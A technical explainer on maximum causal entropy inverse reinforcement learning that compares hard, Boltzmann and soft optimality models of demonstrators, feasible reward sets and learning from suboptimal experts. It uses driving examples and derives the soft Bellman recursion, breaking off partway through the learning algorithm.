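# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning: modelling the demonstrator as softly or perfectly optimal

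## Why does inferring a reward require a model of the demonstrator?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each step a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function, which represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Engineers call this inverse optimal control and usually speak of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice.

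People infer rewards mostly because rewards are hard to write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat the well-known example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Most people could show the robot what to do, but few could write the reward as a formula. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

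Every inverse reinforcement learning method must assume something about how the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour the observer sees, chooses actions given a reward. Early methods assumed that the demonstrator always takes a best action. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes instead that better actions are more likely and that no action is impossible. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

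### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. For example, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled driving on the roads around Pittsburgh this way and fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers.

At each step the driver is in a *state* $s$, here one of the more than 300,000 road segments on the Pittsburgh map. The driver chooses an *action* $a$, here one of the turns available at the next intersection. *Transition probabilities* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each possible next state. In the Pittsburgh model they are all zero or one, since a given turn always leads to the same street. For a train passenger with a tight connection, they would lie between zero and one, since the passenger might miss the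 second train.

The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores each step. Ziebart and his co-authors made it a weighted sum of features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turn, so learning the reward meant learning the weights. Most of these rewards are negative, and they stop accumulating at the destination. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. For a trip sure to end, $\gamma$ can be 1.

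A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the discounted total reward along the way:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards for someone who follows policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. An optimal policy has the highest expected return available, and a star marks its values, which satisfy

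$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The optimal action value of turning left is the reward for the turn plus the value of the state it leads to, assuming the driver makes no mistakes afterwards.

### What the behaviour leaves open

Now suppose that the reward is missing. The observer has the map and a record of trips, and wants to recover the weights.

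Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it fits any record of trips. Doubling all the rewards does not change which routes are best. Gleave and Toyer separate harmless differences like this one from differences that change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach. If a driver has never been near a toll bridge, the trips may not show how much that driver minds tolls. More data of the same kind may not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, a point they credit to Stuart Russell in 1998.

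The other difficulty is that an action can reflect either a preference or a mistake. Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway that takes 20 minutes and a river road that takes 23, and one morning chooses the river road. The driver may like the view, may have missed the turning for the motorway, or may have wrongly believed that the motorway was jammed. Each explanation implies something different about the reward, but the observed trip is the same in every case.

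To infer rewards from actions, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a demonstrator's policy depends on the reward function. If any rule is allowed, the behaviour doesn't constrain the reward. For example, a driver who seeks the worst route under one reward function behaves exactly like a driver who seeks the best route under its negative.

Even with a behavioural model, the reward remains ambiguous. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that under each of the three usual models, a set of rewards, called the feasible reward set, is consistent with the demonstrator's policy, even when the observer knows that policy exactly. The model does, however, determine how to interpret departures from the best action.

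### Three behavioural models

Most algorithms use one of three models, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under *hard optimality* the demonstrator takes only actions that maximise expected return:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\text{ only if }\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

A perfectly optimal demonstrator may choose among actions that tie for best with any probabilities, but gives every other action probability zero. Skalse and Abate say this assumption is often unrealistic because people make mistakes and have limited information and cognitive resources.

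*Boltzmann rationality* keeps the optimal action values but turns them into probabilities, using the function known as softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

When the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is zero, the demonstrator picks actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its choices approach hard optimality. In between, an action that loses a little value is slightly less likely to be chosen, and one that loses a lot is very unlikely.

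*Soft optimality*, the model behind maximum causal entropy, changes what the demonstrator maximises:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi'(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the choice of action is. It is zero if the demonstrator is certain to take one action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. The demonstrator earns a bonus for randomising at every step, weighted by the temperature $\alpha$. Gleave and Toyer explain the bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the bonus and restores hard optimality, while the choices become uniformly random as $\alpha$ grows without limit. The policy that solves this problem is again a softmax, but over action values from a softened version of the recursion above.

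For a single decision, Boltzmann rationality and soft optimality coincide, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. They differ for sequences of decisions, as a small example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. Three routes lead from A to B, all with the same reward. At A the driver chooses between a road that runs straight through and a road that later forks in two. A Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good actions and takes each half the time, so the undivided route gets 50% of the trips and the other two get 25% each. In the maximum entropy model, each route gets a third. The fork raises the value of the road that leads to it, because a driver who can randomise later collects more of the entropy bonus. Real drivers may not respond to forks in this way, but the two models predict different traffic from the same reward.

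(Notation varies a good deal. Rawat and Rust, following the habit in economics, write $\beta$ for the discount factor and $\sigma$ for the temperature, while Lazzati and Metelli divide by $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula where most others multiply.)

In the river road example, the same ten trips imply different rewards under different models of the driver. Let each minute count as −1, let the view be worth $w$ minutes to the driver, and suppose that the driver takes the river road on two mornings out of ten. Under hard optimality both roads must be optimal, since the driver uses both, so $w$ is exactly 3. Under either of the softer models, the odds of two to eight give $w = 3 - 1.39\,\alpha$. The view is then worth about 1.6 minutes at a temperature $\alpha$ of 1 minute, and about 0.2 at a temperature of 2. At 2.5 the estimate is negative, because a driver indifferent to the view would take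 the river road on about 23% of mornings through mistakes alone. A driver who takes it on only 20% must therefore mildly dislike the view.

### A short history

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem for control engineering before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. He asked which performance indices make a given control law optimal, and answered the question for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked the same question about Markov decision processes. They characterised all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal, found that there were very many, and proposed heuristics for picking one that separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement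 Learning*, assumed a reward linear in known features and looked for a policy whose feature expectations (the expected totals of those features over a trajectory) match the demonstrator's.

Matching was ambiguous too, because many policies and mixtures of policies produce the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) resolved this by choosing, among the distributions over routes that match, the one with the highest entropy, which adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the match. Their method suited deterministic settings, such as a road map, but relied on an approximation elsewhere. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen by then. This made the approach sound for environments where chance affects what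 happens between actions. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir had introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the Boltzmann model and returns a probability distribution over rewards. Economists had separately reached much the same formulas, which Rawat and Rust trace to Rust's 1987 work extending Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices.

### Imitation and preference inference

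Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons researchers infer a reward. One is to reproduce or predict the demonstrator's behaviour, called imitation, in which the reward is only a tool. The other is to learn what the demonstrator wants, called preference inference, and this requires the reward itself to be right.

Imitating the demonstrator is less demanding than recovering the reward. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Imitation is also much easier to check. Ziebart and colleagues did not know the taxi drivers' true reward weights, but they could still test their model on trips held back from training. Its most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the driver's route, against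 72% for a model that predicts the fastest route.

An algorithm that only aims to imitate could copy the demonstrator's actions directly. The usual reason for inferring a reward instead is that a reward carries over to new situations better than a list of actions does. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Jordan Alexander quotes them in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. This is plausible, but a reward that transfers well has to be accurate beyond the behaviour it was inferred from, which makes the problem somewhat closer to preference inference.

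The three temperatures above, each with its own estimate of $w$, all exactly reproduce the driver's choice of the river road on two mornings in ten, so any of them will do for predicting next week's trips. But if roadworks slow the motorway to 23 minutes, the model predicts the river road on 83% of mornings with a temperature of 1, 53% with 2, and 45% with 2.5. Hard optimality, which valued the view at 3 minutes, predicts it every time. The models even disagree about whether this driver would gain or lose from another scenic road, which the city might want to know.

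Economists routinely face this situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues (2022). Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past behaviour does not directly show what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions. A model that only reproduced purchases under the existing tax could not support that conclusion, because whether people are better off is judged by their inferred preferences.

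## What follows if the demonstrator is assumed perfectly optimal?

If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, no alternative can be worth more than the action it takes, so every action limits what the reward can be. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell wrote these limits as linear inequalities, which standard software solves efficiently.

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that it is a list $r$ with one number per state. Label the actions so that the demonstrator always takes $a_1$, and let $T_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The demonstrator's values satisfy $V = r + \gamma T_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma T_{a_1})^{-1} r$. The behaviour is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, so $T_{a_1} V \ge T_a V$ in every state. The reward of the current state drops out,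 as Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in deriving the result, because the demonstrator collects it whatever the action. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(T_{a_1} - T_a)(I - \gamma T_{a_1})^{-1}\, r \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

For example, suppose a taxi driver can wait at the station or the airport, can drive to either at each step, and always chooses the station. The inequalities then reduce to $r(\text{station}) \ge r(\text{airport})$, so we can't tell how much larger the station's reward is, or whether it is larger at all.

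To avoid constant rewards, which always pass, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that separates the demonstrator's action most clearly from the next best one:

$$\max_r \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[(T_{a_1} - T_a)(I - \gamma T_{a_1})^{-1} r\Big]_s - \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|, \qquad |r(s)| \le r_{\max}.$$

The bound $r_{\max}$ stops the margin from growing without limit. The penalty $\lambda$ favours small rewards in few states, which The Gradient compares to regularisation in supervised learning. With a bound of 1 and a small penalty, the taxi driver's inferred rewards are +1 for the station and −1 for the airport. If $\lambda$ exceeds 2, both are zero. The driver's behaviour is the same in both cases, so these values come from the bound and the penalty.

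### Feature matching and maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng avoided having to pick the right reward by showing that matching the demonstrator's feature expectations is enough for imitation. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of its feature expectations. When two policies have feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, their expected returns differ by at most $\epsilon$ for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

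Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. Finding the weights is the same calculation that a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points. With $k$ features, the number of demonstrated trajectories that suffices is

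$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For ten features, an error of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, that is about 12,000 trajectories. The number of states does not enter the formula.

The output is a list of policies. A designer can pick an acceptable one, or the learner can choose among them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to convert such a mixture into a single policy with the same expected return. The reward weights found in each round may differ from the demonstrator's, since they only need to separate the demonstrator from the policies already on the list.

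Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a single reward that would carry over to new maps and destinations. Let $f_i$ be the features of the demonstrated route on map $i$, and let $L_i$ measure how far another route departs from it, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. In its simplest form, their method solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \; \tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{C}{n} \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f_i + \xi_i \;\ge\; \max_{f}\,\big[\, w \cdot f + L_i(f)\,\big].$$

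The demonstrated route must score better than every alternative, and by a larger margin when the alternative is very different. The slack $\xi_i$ lets a demonstration fall short of this margin, with a penalty set by $C$. Zero weights now incur this penalty because they give every route the same score, which leaves no margin.

To solve this for large maps, Ratliff and colleagues repeatedly planned the best route under the current reward plus the loss, compared its features with the demonstrated ones, and adjusted the weights. A single example route on a satellite image taught the planner to follow roads elsewhere, and a different example taught it to choose routes hidden among trees. They also trained a classifier to predict the demonstrator's next move directly, which was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor routes. They aimed to reproduce behaviour and took no position on whether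 a real reward lay behind it.

### What imperfect demonstrations do

The driver choosing between the 20-minute motorway and the 23-minute river road might also take a 25-minute back street with no view one morning in ten, perhaps out of habit or by mistake. Under hard optimality, all three roads must then be equally good. The motorway and the back street differ only in time, so saving time must be worth nothing to the driver. The river road must be equally good too, so the view must also be worth nothing. One bad trip therefore overrides all the evidence from the other nine, and it would do the same among a thousand. Under soft optimality, no action is impossible, so the bad trip would only shift the estimate.

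Feature matching has a related problem. If the driver takes the motorway seven times, the river road twice and the back street once, the average trip lasts 21.1 minutes and includes 0.2 of a view. On a plot of minutes against view, the three roads form a triangle, and the driver's average lies inside it. Unless both reward weights are zero, the best achievable points are a corner or an edge of the triangle, so no optimal policy matches the driver. A mixture of policies can still match the driver's average, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitation still holds, but no informative reward makes that mixture optimal.

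Slack variables keep maximum margin planning solvable when the demonstrator makes mistakes, but they do not explain those mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues argue that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. On their Pittsburgh taxi data, its predicted routes shared about 75% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 79% for maximum entropy. It matched at least 90% of the route on 47% of trips, compared with 53% for maximum entropy. Despite the mistakes in ordinary driving, the method predicted routes only modestly less well than maximum entropy.

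### The feasible reward set

More recent work in this tradition first uses a linear program to compute all the rewards that fit, then chooses among them. A policy's occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares add up to 1, and the policy's return, scaled by $1-\gamma$, is $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, or $r \cdot d$ for short. An optimal policy maximises $r \cdot d$ over all achievable occupancy measures.

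Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for the lowest values $v(s)$ that no policy can exceed. A reward is therefore feasible for a demonstrator with occupancy measure $d_E$ exactly when some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \;\text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) = r \cdot d_E,$$

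where $\mu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The inequality makes $v$ a ceiling on what anyone can earn, and the equality requires the demonstrator to reach it. Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a computer can test any reward, or search for the best one by a chosen criterion.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use an equivalent description from Metelli and colleagues (2021). If the demonstrator is optimal from every state, each feasible reward has the form

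$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - \zeta(s,a),$$

where $\zeta$ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping, which changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. The term $\zeta$ is how much worse each untaken action is, and an optimal demonstrator puts no upper limit on it. Watching someone always take the motorway cannot show whether the river road is slightly worse or terrible.

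Someone who has to act in a new environment still needs to settle on one reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that some existing methods pick any feasible reward, which may not be the right one, while others plan for the least favourable feasible reward, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. They instead maximise average return over the feasible set. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid. This average depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They propose weightings without this bias and derive formulas for the centroid under hard optimality, soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality.

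More demonstrators can also narrow the set. Poiani and colleagues combine one optimal demonstrator with others who each lose at most a known amount. Suppose the optimal driver takes the motorway, so the view is worth at most 3 minutes. If a second driver takes the river road and loses at most 1 minute, the view must be worth at least 2. The second driver helps because the choice was different and nearly as good. A driver who copies the first, or whose loss has no known limit, doesn't narrow the set. Poiani and colleagues prove that learning the narrower set is never easier than the single-demonstrator problem, and that it can take many more samples when the suboptimal demonstrators act randomly.

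### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator altogether. They declare each demonstrator $k$ to be at most $\varepsilon_k$ worse than optimal, which replaces the equality in the linear program with

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) - r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

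The result is the intersection of the demonstrators' feasible reward sets. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, so that $\varepsilon_k$ has a fixed meaning. The declared limits are also assumed to exclude none of the target rewards.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the intersection. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks if

$$\varepsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the newcomer's limit, $Z$ is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and $\alpha$ is the share of time the newcomer spends outside it. The proof constructs a reward that the newcomer rules out. It pays $1/|Z|$ for each pair in $Z$ and nothing elsewhere, so all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, while the newcomer loses $\alpha/|Z|$. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. A limit of 0.1, the value in the experiments below,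 could meet it only if earlier demonstrators had visited fewer than ten pairs. The exact condition is that some reward still in the set would make the newcomer lose more than $\varepsilon'$.

A smaller set is useful only if it closes in on the right rewards. Let $d^*$ be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy, and let the gap be the most that this policy loses under any reward left in the set. Kim and colleagues bound the gap in two ways. One bound applies when the demonstrators, or a weighted average of them, come close to optimal behaviour:

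$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\varepsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon \big\},$$

where the minimum runs over the demonstrators and all their weighted averages.

The other bound can hold even when every demonstrator is poor. A reward is wrong if the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$ under it. For a given wrong reward, suppose some demonstrator $k$ loses at least $\varepsilon_k - \delta$ under a correct reward, close to its limit of $\varepsilon_k$, and trails the optimal policy by even more under the wrong one. Since the optimal policy is itself more than $\delta$ behind the best policy for the wrong reward, $k$ loses more than $\varepsilon_k$ under that reward, so its limit excludes it. If the demonstrators can exclude every wrong reward in this way, the gap is at most $\delta$.

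Suppose the only driver on record takes the 25-minute back street and loses at most 5 minutes by doing so. Let each minute count as −1 again. If the view were worth 4 minutes, the river road would count as a 19-minute trip and the driver would be losing 6. The 5-minute limit therefore excludes any value above 3 minutes for the view, so the motorway must be a best road even though nobody on record has taken it. But the condition is hard to meet. If the reward could favour long trips, the back street would be the best choice, and ruling out such a reward would require another driver, because this driver's limit does not exclude it.

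### The comparison with maximum entropy

Kim and colleagues also construct a case, with one decision and two actions, in which a maximum entropy estimator stays wrong. A good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, and $m$ bad demonstrators always take the worse one. The estimator gives each demonstrator a rationality coefficient that depends on its declared limit, then finds the reward that makes all their choices most likely. With enough bad demonstrators, the estimated reward favours the worse action by a constant amount, however close the good demonstrator is to perfect. If the coefficients are 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the estimated reward at least 0.5 higher for the worse action. In the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing, so the good one determines the answer.

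The example depends on the fixed coefficients. Any positive coefficient treats a demonstrator's choices as evidence of what is good, which is wrong for people who always choose the worse action. An estimator that could set their coefficient to zero would ignore them too. The example therefore shows a problem with pooling demonstrators under a bad guess at their rationality, not with every use of soft optimality.

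Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in a 20 × 20 grid world with 20 portals that can serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and otherwise took the best route without them. They recorded 100 trajectories per demonstrator and averaged the results over 20 random maps. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
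|---|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each newcomer knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal, all different | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal, all different | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The specialists each know a single portal, and none is close to optimal. Their limits together still nearly recover a correct reward, while the maximum entropy estimate barely improves.

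The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fine-tuned to score solutions to arithmetic problems that need one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The test was whether the model scored a correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool name. Over ten runs, the feasible-set method succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

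The setup of both experiments somewhat favours the feasible-set method. The maximum entropy baseline used a rationality coefficient of 1 for every demonstrator, regardless of how much each one knew, and the grid-world demonstrators followed fixed rules that such a coefficient may describe badly. The feasible-set method also had extra information. A constant reward satisfies all its constraints, so the method picks the feasible reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. In the arithmetic task, that baseline policy consisted of solutions with the placeholder in every call, which gave the method information that the demonstrators' most common error is bad. The results show that the method can learn from specialists, but not how it would compare with a well-tuned soft model given the same information.

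The main drawback of the approach is that someone has to supply the limits. If the back-street driver's limit were 4 minutes, no value of the view would satisfy it, since the motorway alone is 5 minutes faster. If it were 7 minutes, the view could be worth up to 5 minutes, and the river road might be best after all. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. In their experiments they set every limit to 0.1 and still did well, though they knew the optimal behaviour and could check their results against it.

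## How does maximum causal entropy infer a reward?

Abbeel and Ng matched the demonstrator's feature expectations by mixing optimal policies. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning also matches them, but does not require an optimal policy. Among all the policies that match, it selects the one whose actions are most random, and the same calculation gives the reward weights.

The selection rests on E. T. Jaynes's 1957 principle of maximum entropy. When several probability distributions fit the known facts, the principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions. If all we know about a die is that its rolls average 3.5, we give each face a probability of one sixth. A die that lands only on 3 or 4 could have the same average, but we have no reason to assume the other faces never come up. Ziebart and colleagues also showed that choosing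 the highest-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case prediction loss.

### Causal entropy

To apply the principle to a sequence of decisions, we have to specify what the demonstrator knew at each one. A driver heading for a drawbridge knows the roads travelled so far, but not whether the bridge will be up. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions up to that point:

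$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1}).$$

Here $S_{0:t}$ stands for the states from the start up to time $t$. Ordinary conditional entropy looks similar, but it conditions every action on the states all the way to the final step $N$, including those that come after the action:

$$H(A \mid S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{0:N}, A_{0:t-1}).$$

If a driver tosses a coin to choose a turn at a junction, the causal entropy is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The conditional entropy is zero, because it also conditions on future states, and the next road determines which way the driver turned. On a road map, the conditional entropy is zero for every policy, so maximising it would not favour any of them. When outcomes are random, conditioning on the future also allows a model in which the driver heads for the drawbridge only on days when it will be down.

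Ziebart and colleagues were reacting to conditional random fields, a standard tool for tasks such as labelling the words in a sentence. These models condition on the whole input, which is reasonable for a finished sentence, but an agent in an uncertain world does not know its future states when it acts.

The joint entropy of states and actions has a different flaw. Gleave and Toyer split it into the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so a policy can raise it by seeking out random events. A driver who always chooses a ferry that sails on half of all days would gain 0.69 nats of entropy, even though the choice itself isn't random. If every action has only one possible outcome, the transitions have no entropy, and the joint entropy equals the causal entropy.

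The definition of causal entropy lets an action depend on the entire past, but in a Markov decision process whose features add up step by step, the solution is a policy that depends only on the current state and, if there is a deadline, the time. *A Practitioner’s Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) gives an example where the earlier path matters. Ships from the east and from the west pass through the same channel on the way to a port, then go round an island on opposite sides. A policy that depends only on position gives each side a probability of one half. It could predict the side better only if the state included where the ship came from.

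The same definition works when the demonstrator sees only part of the state. Ziebart and colleagues simulated a mechanic who tests and replaces parts of a car that won't start, knowing only the test results so far. Their model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

### The constrained problem and its dual

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the features of a step, $\mu(\pi)$ the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat\mu$ the demonstrator's average features over the recorded trajectories. Assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities. The problem is then

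$$\max_\pi \; H(A \,\|\, S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \hat\mu,$$

where the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and $\gamma$ discounts later entropy in the same way as later features. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe this as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the unknown process is the demonstrator's policy and the known one is the environment.

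So far there is no reward in the problem. It appears when we solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, which replace each constraint with a price per unit of mismatch:

$$\Lambda(\pi, \theta) = H(A \,\|\, S) + \theta \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu\big).$$

For fixed prices $\theta$, the policy has no effect on $\theta \cdot \hat\mu$. The rest of the expression is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\theta \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

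This is the objective of a softly optimal demonstrator with reward $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$ and temperature 1, so the multipliers act as reward weights. Soft optimality follows from matching the features and otherwise maximising causal entropy, so the derivation doesn't need to assume it.

The temperature of 1 is a convention. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so $\theta$ measures rewards in units of the temperature.

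Let $g(\theta)$ be the highest value of $\Lambda(\pi,\theta)$ that any policy achieves. We find the right weights by minimising $g$ over $\theta$, which is called the dual problem. At the minimum, the softly optimal policy for $\theta$ has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator.

### The soft Bellman recursion

Evaluating $g(\theta)$ means finding the best policy for given weights. We can start with the last decision. In state $s$, the agent chooses probabilities $p(a)$ to maximise

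$$\sum_a p(a)\,\big[Q(a) - \log p(a)\big], \qquad Q(a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so $Q(a) - \log p(a)$ must be the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}},$$

and the common value of $Q(a) - \log p(a)$ is $\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}$. That is also the most the agent can obtain from state $s$, called its soft value. One step earlier, the agent faces the same problem, except that $Q$ now includes the average soft value of the next state. Working backwards in this way gives the soft Bellman equations:

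$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{soft}}(s'),$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)\big).$$

If the number of steps is fixed, $Q^{\text{soft}}$, $V^{\text{soft}}$ and $\pi$ also depend on the time step. If there is no final step and $\gamma$ is below 1, repeating the calculation converges to a unique solution.

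The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. Two roads worth −20 each have a soft value of −19.31, while two roads worth −20 and −23 have a soft value of −19.95. The ordinary maximum is −20 in both cases. The soft value is higher because it includes an entropy bonus, which is larger when the options are closer in value. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the fork adds $\log 2$ to the value of the road that leads to it, so the odds of taking that road are two to one.

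Ziebart and colleagues point out that replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum gives value iteration, the classic algorithm for computing optimal policies. With the temperature written out, the soft value is $\alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$, which approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ goes to zero. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the two roads worth −20 each have a combined soft value of −19.93. The softening applies only to the agent's choice of action, and the algorithm still takes an ordinary average over next states.

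### The learning algorithm

The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and repeats three steps until the features match.

1. *Backward pass.* Run the soft Bellman recursion from the last step to the first, which gives the policy $\pi_\theta$ for the current weights.
2. *Forward pass.* Starting from the initial state probabilities $D_0(s)$, compute the probability of being in each state at each later time, $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$. Adding up the features with these probabilities gives $\mu(\pi_\theta)$.
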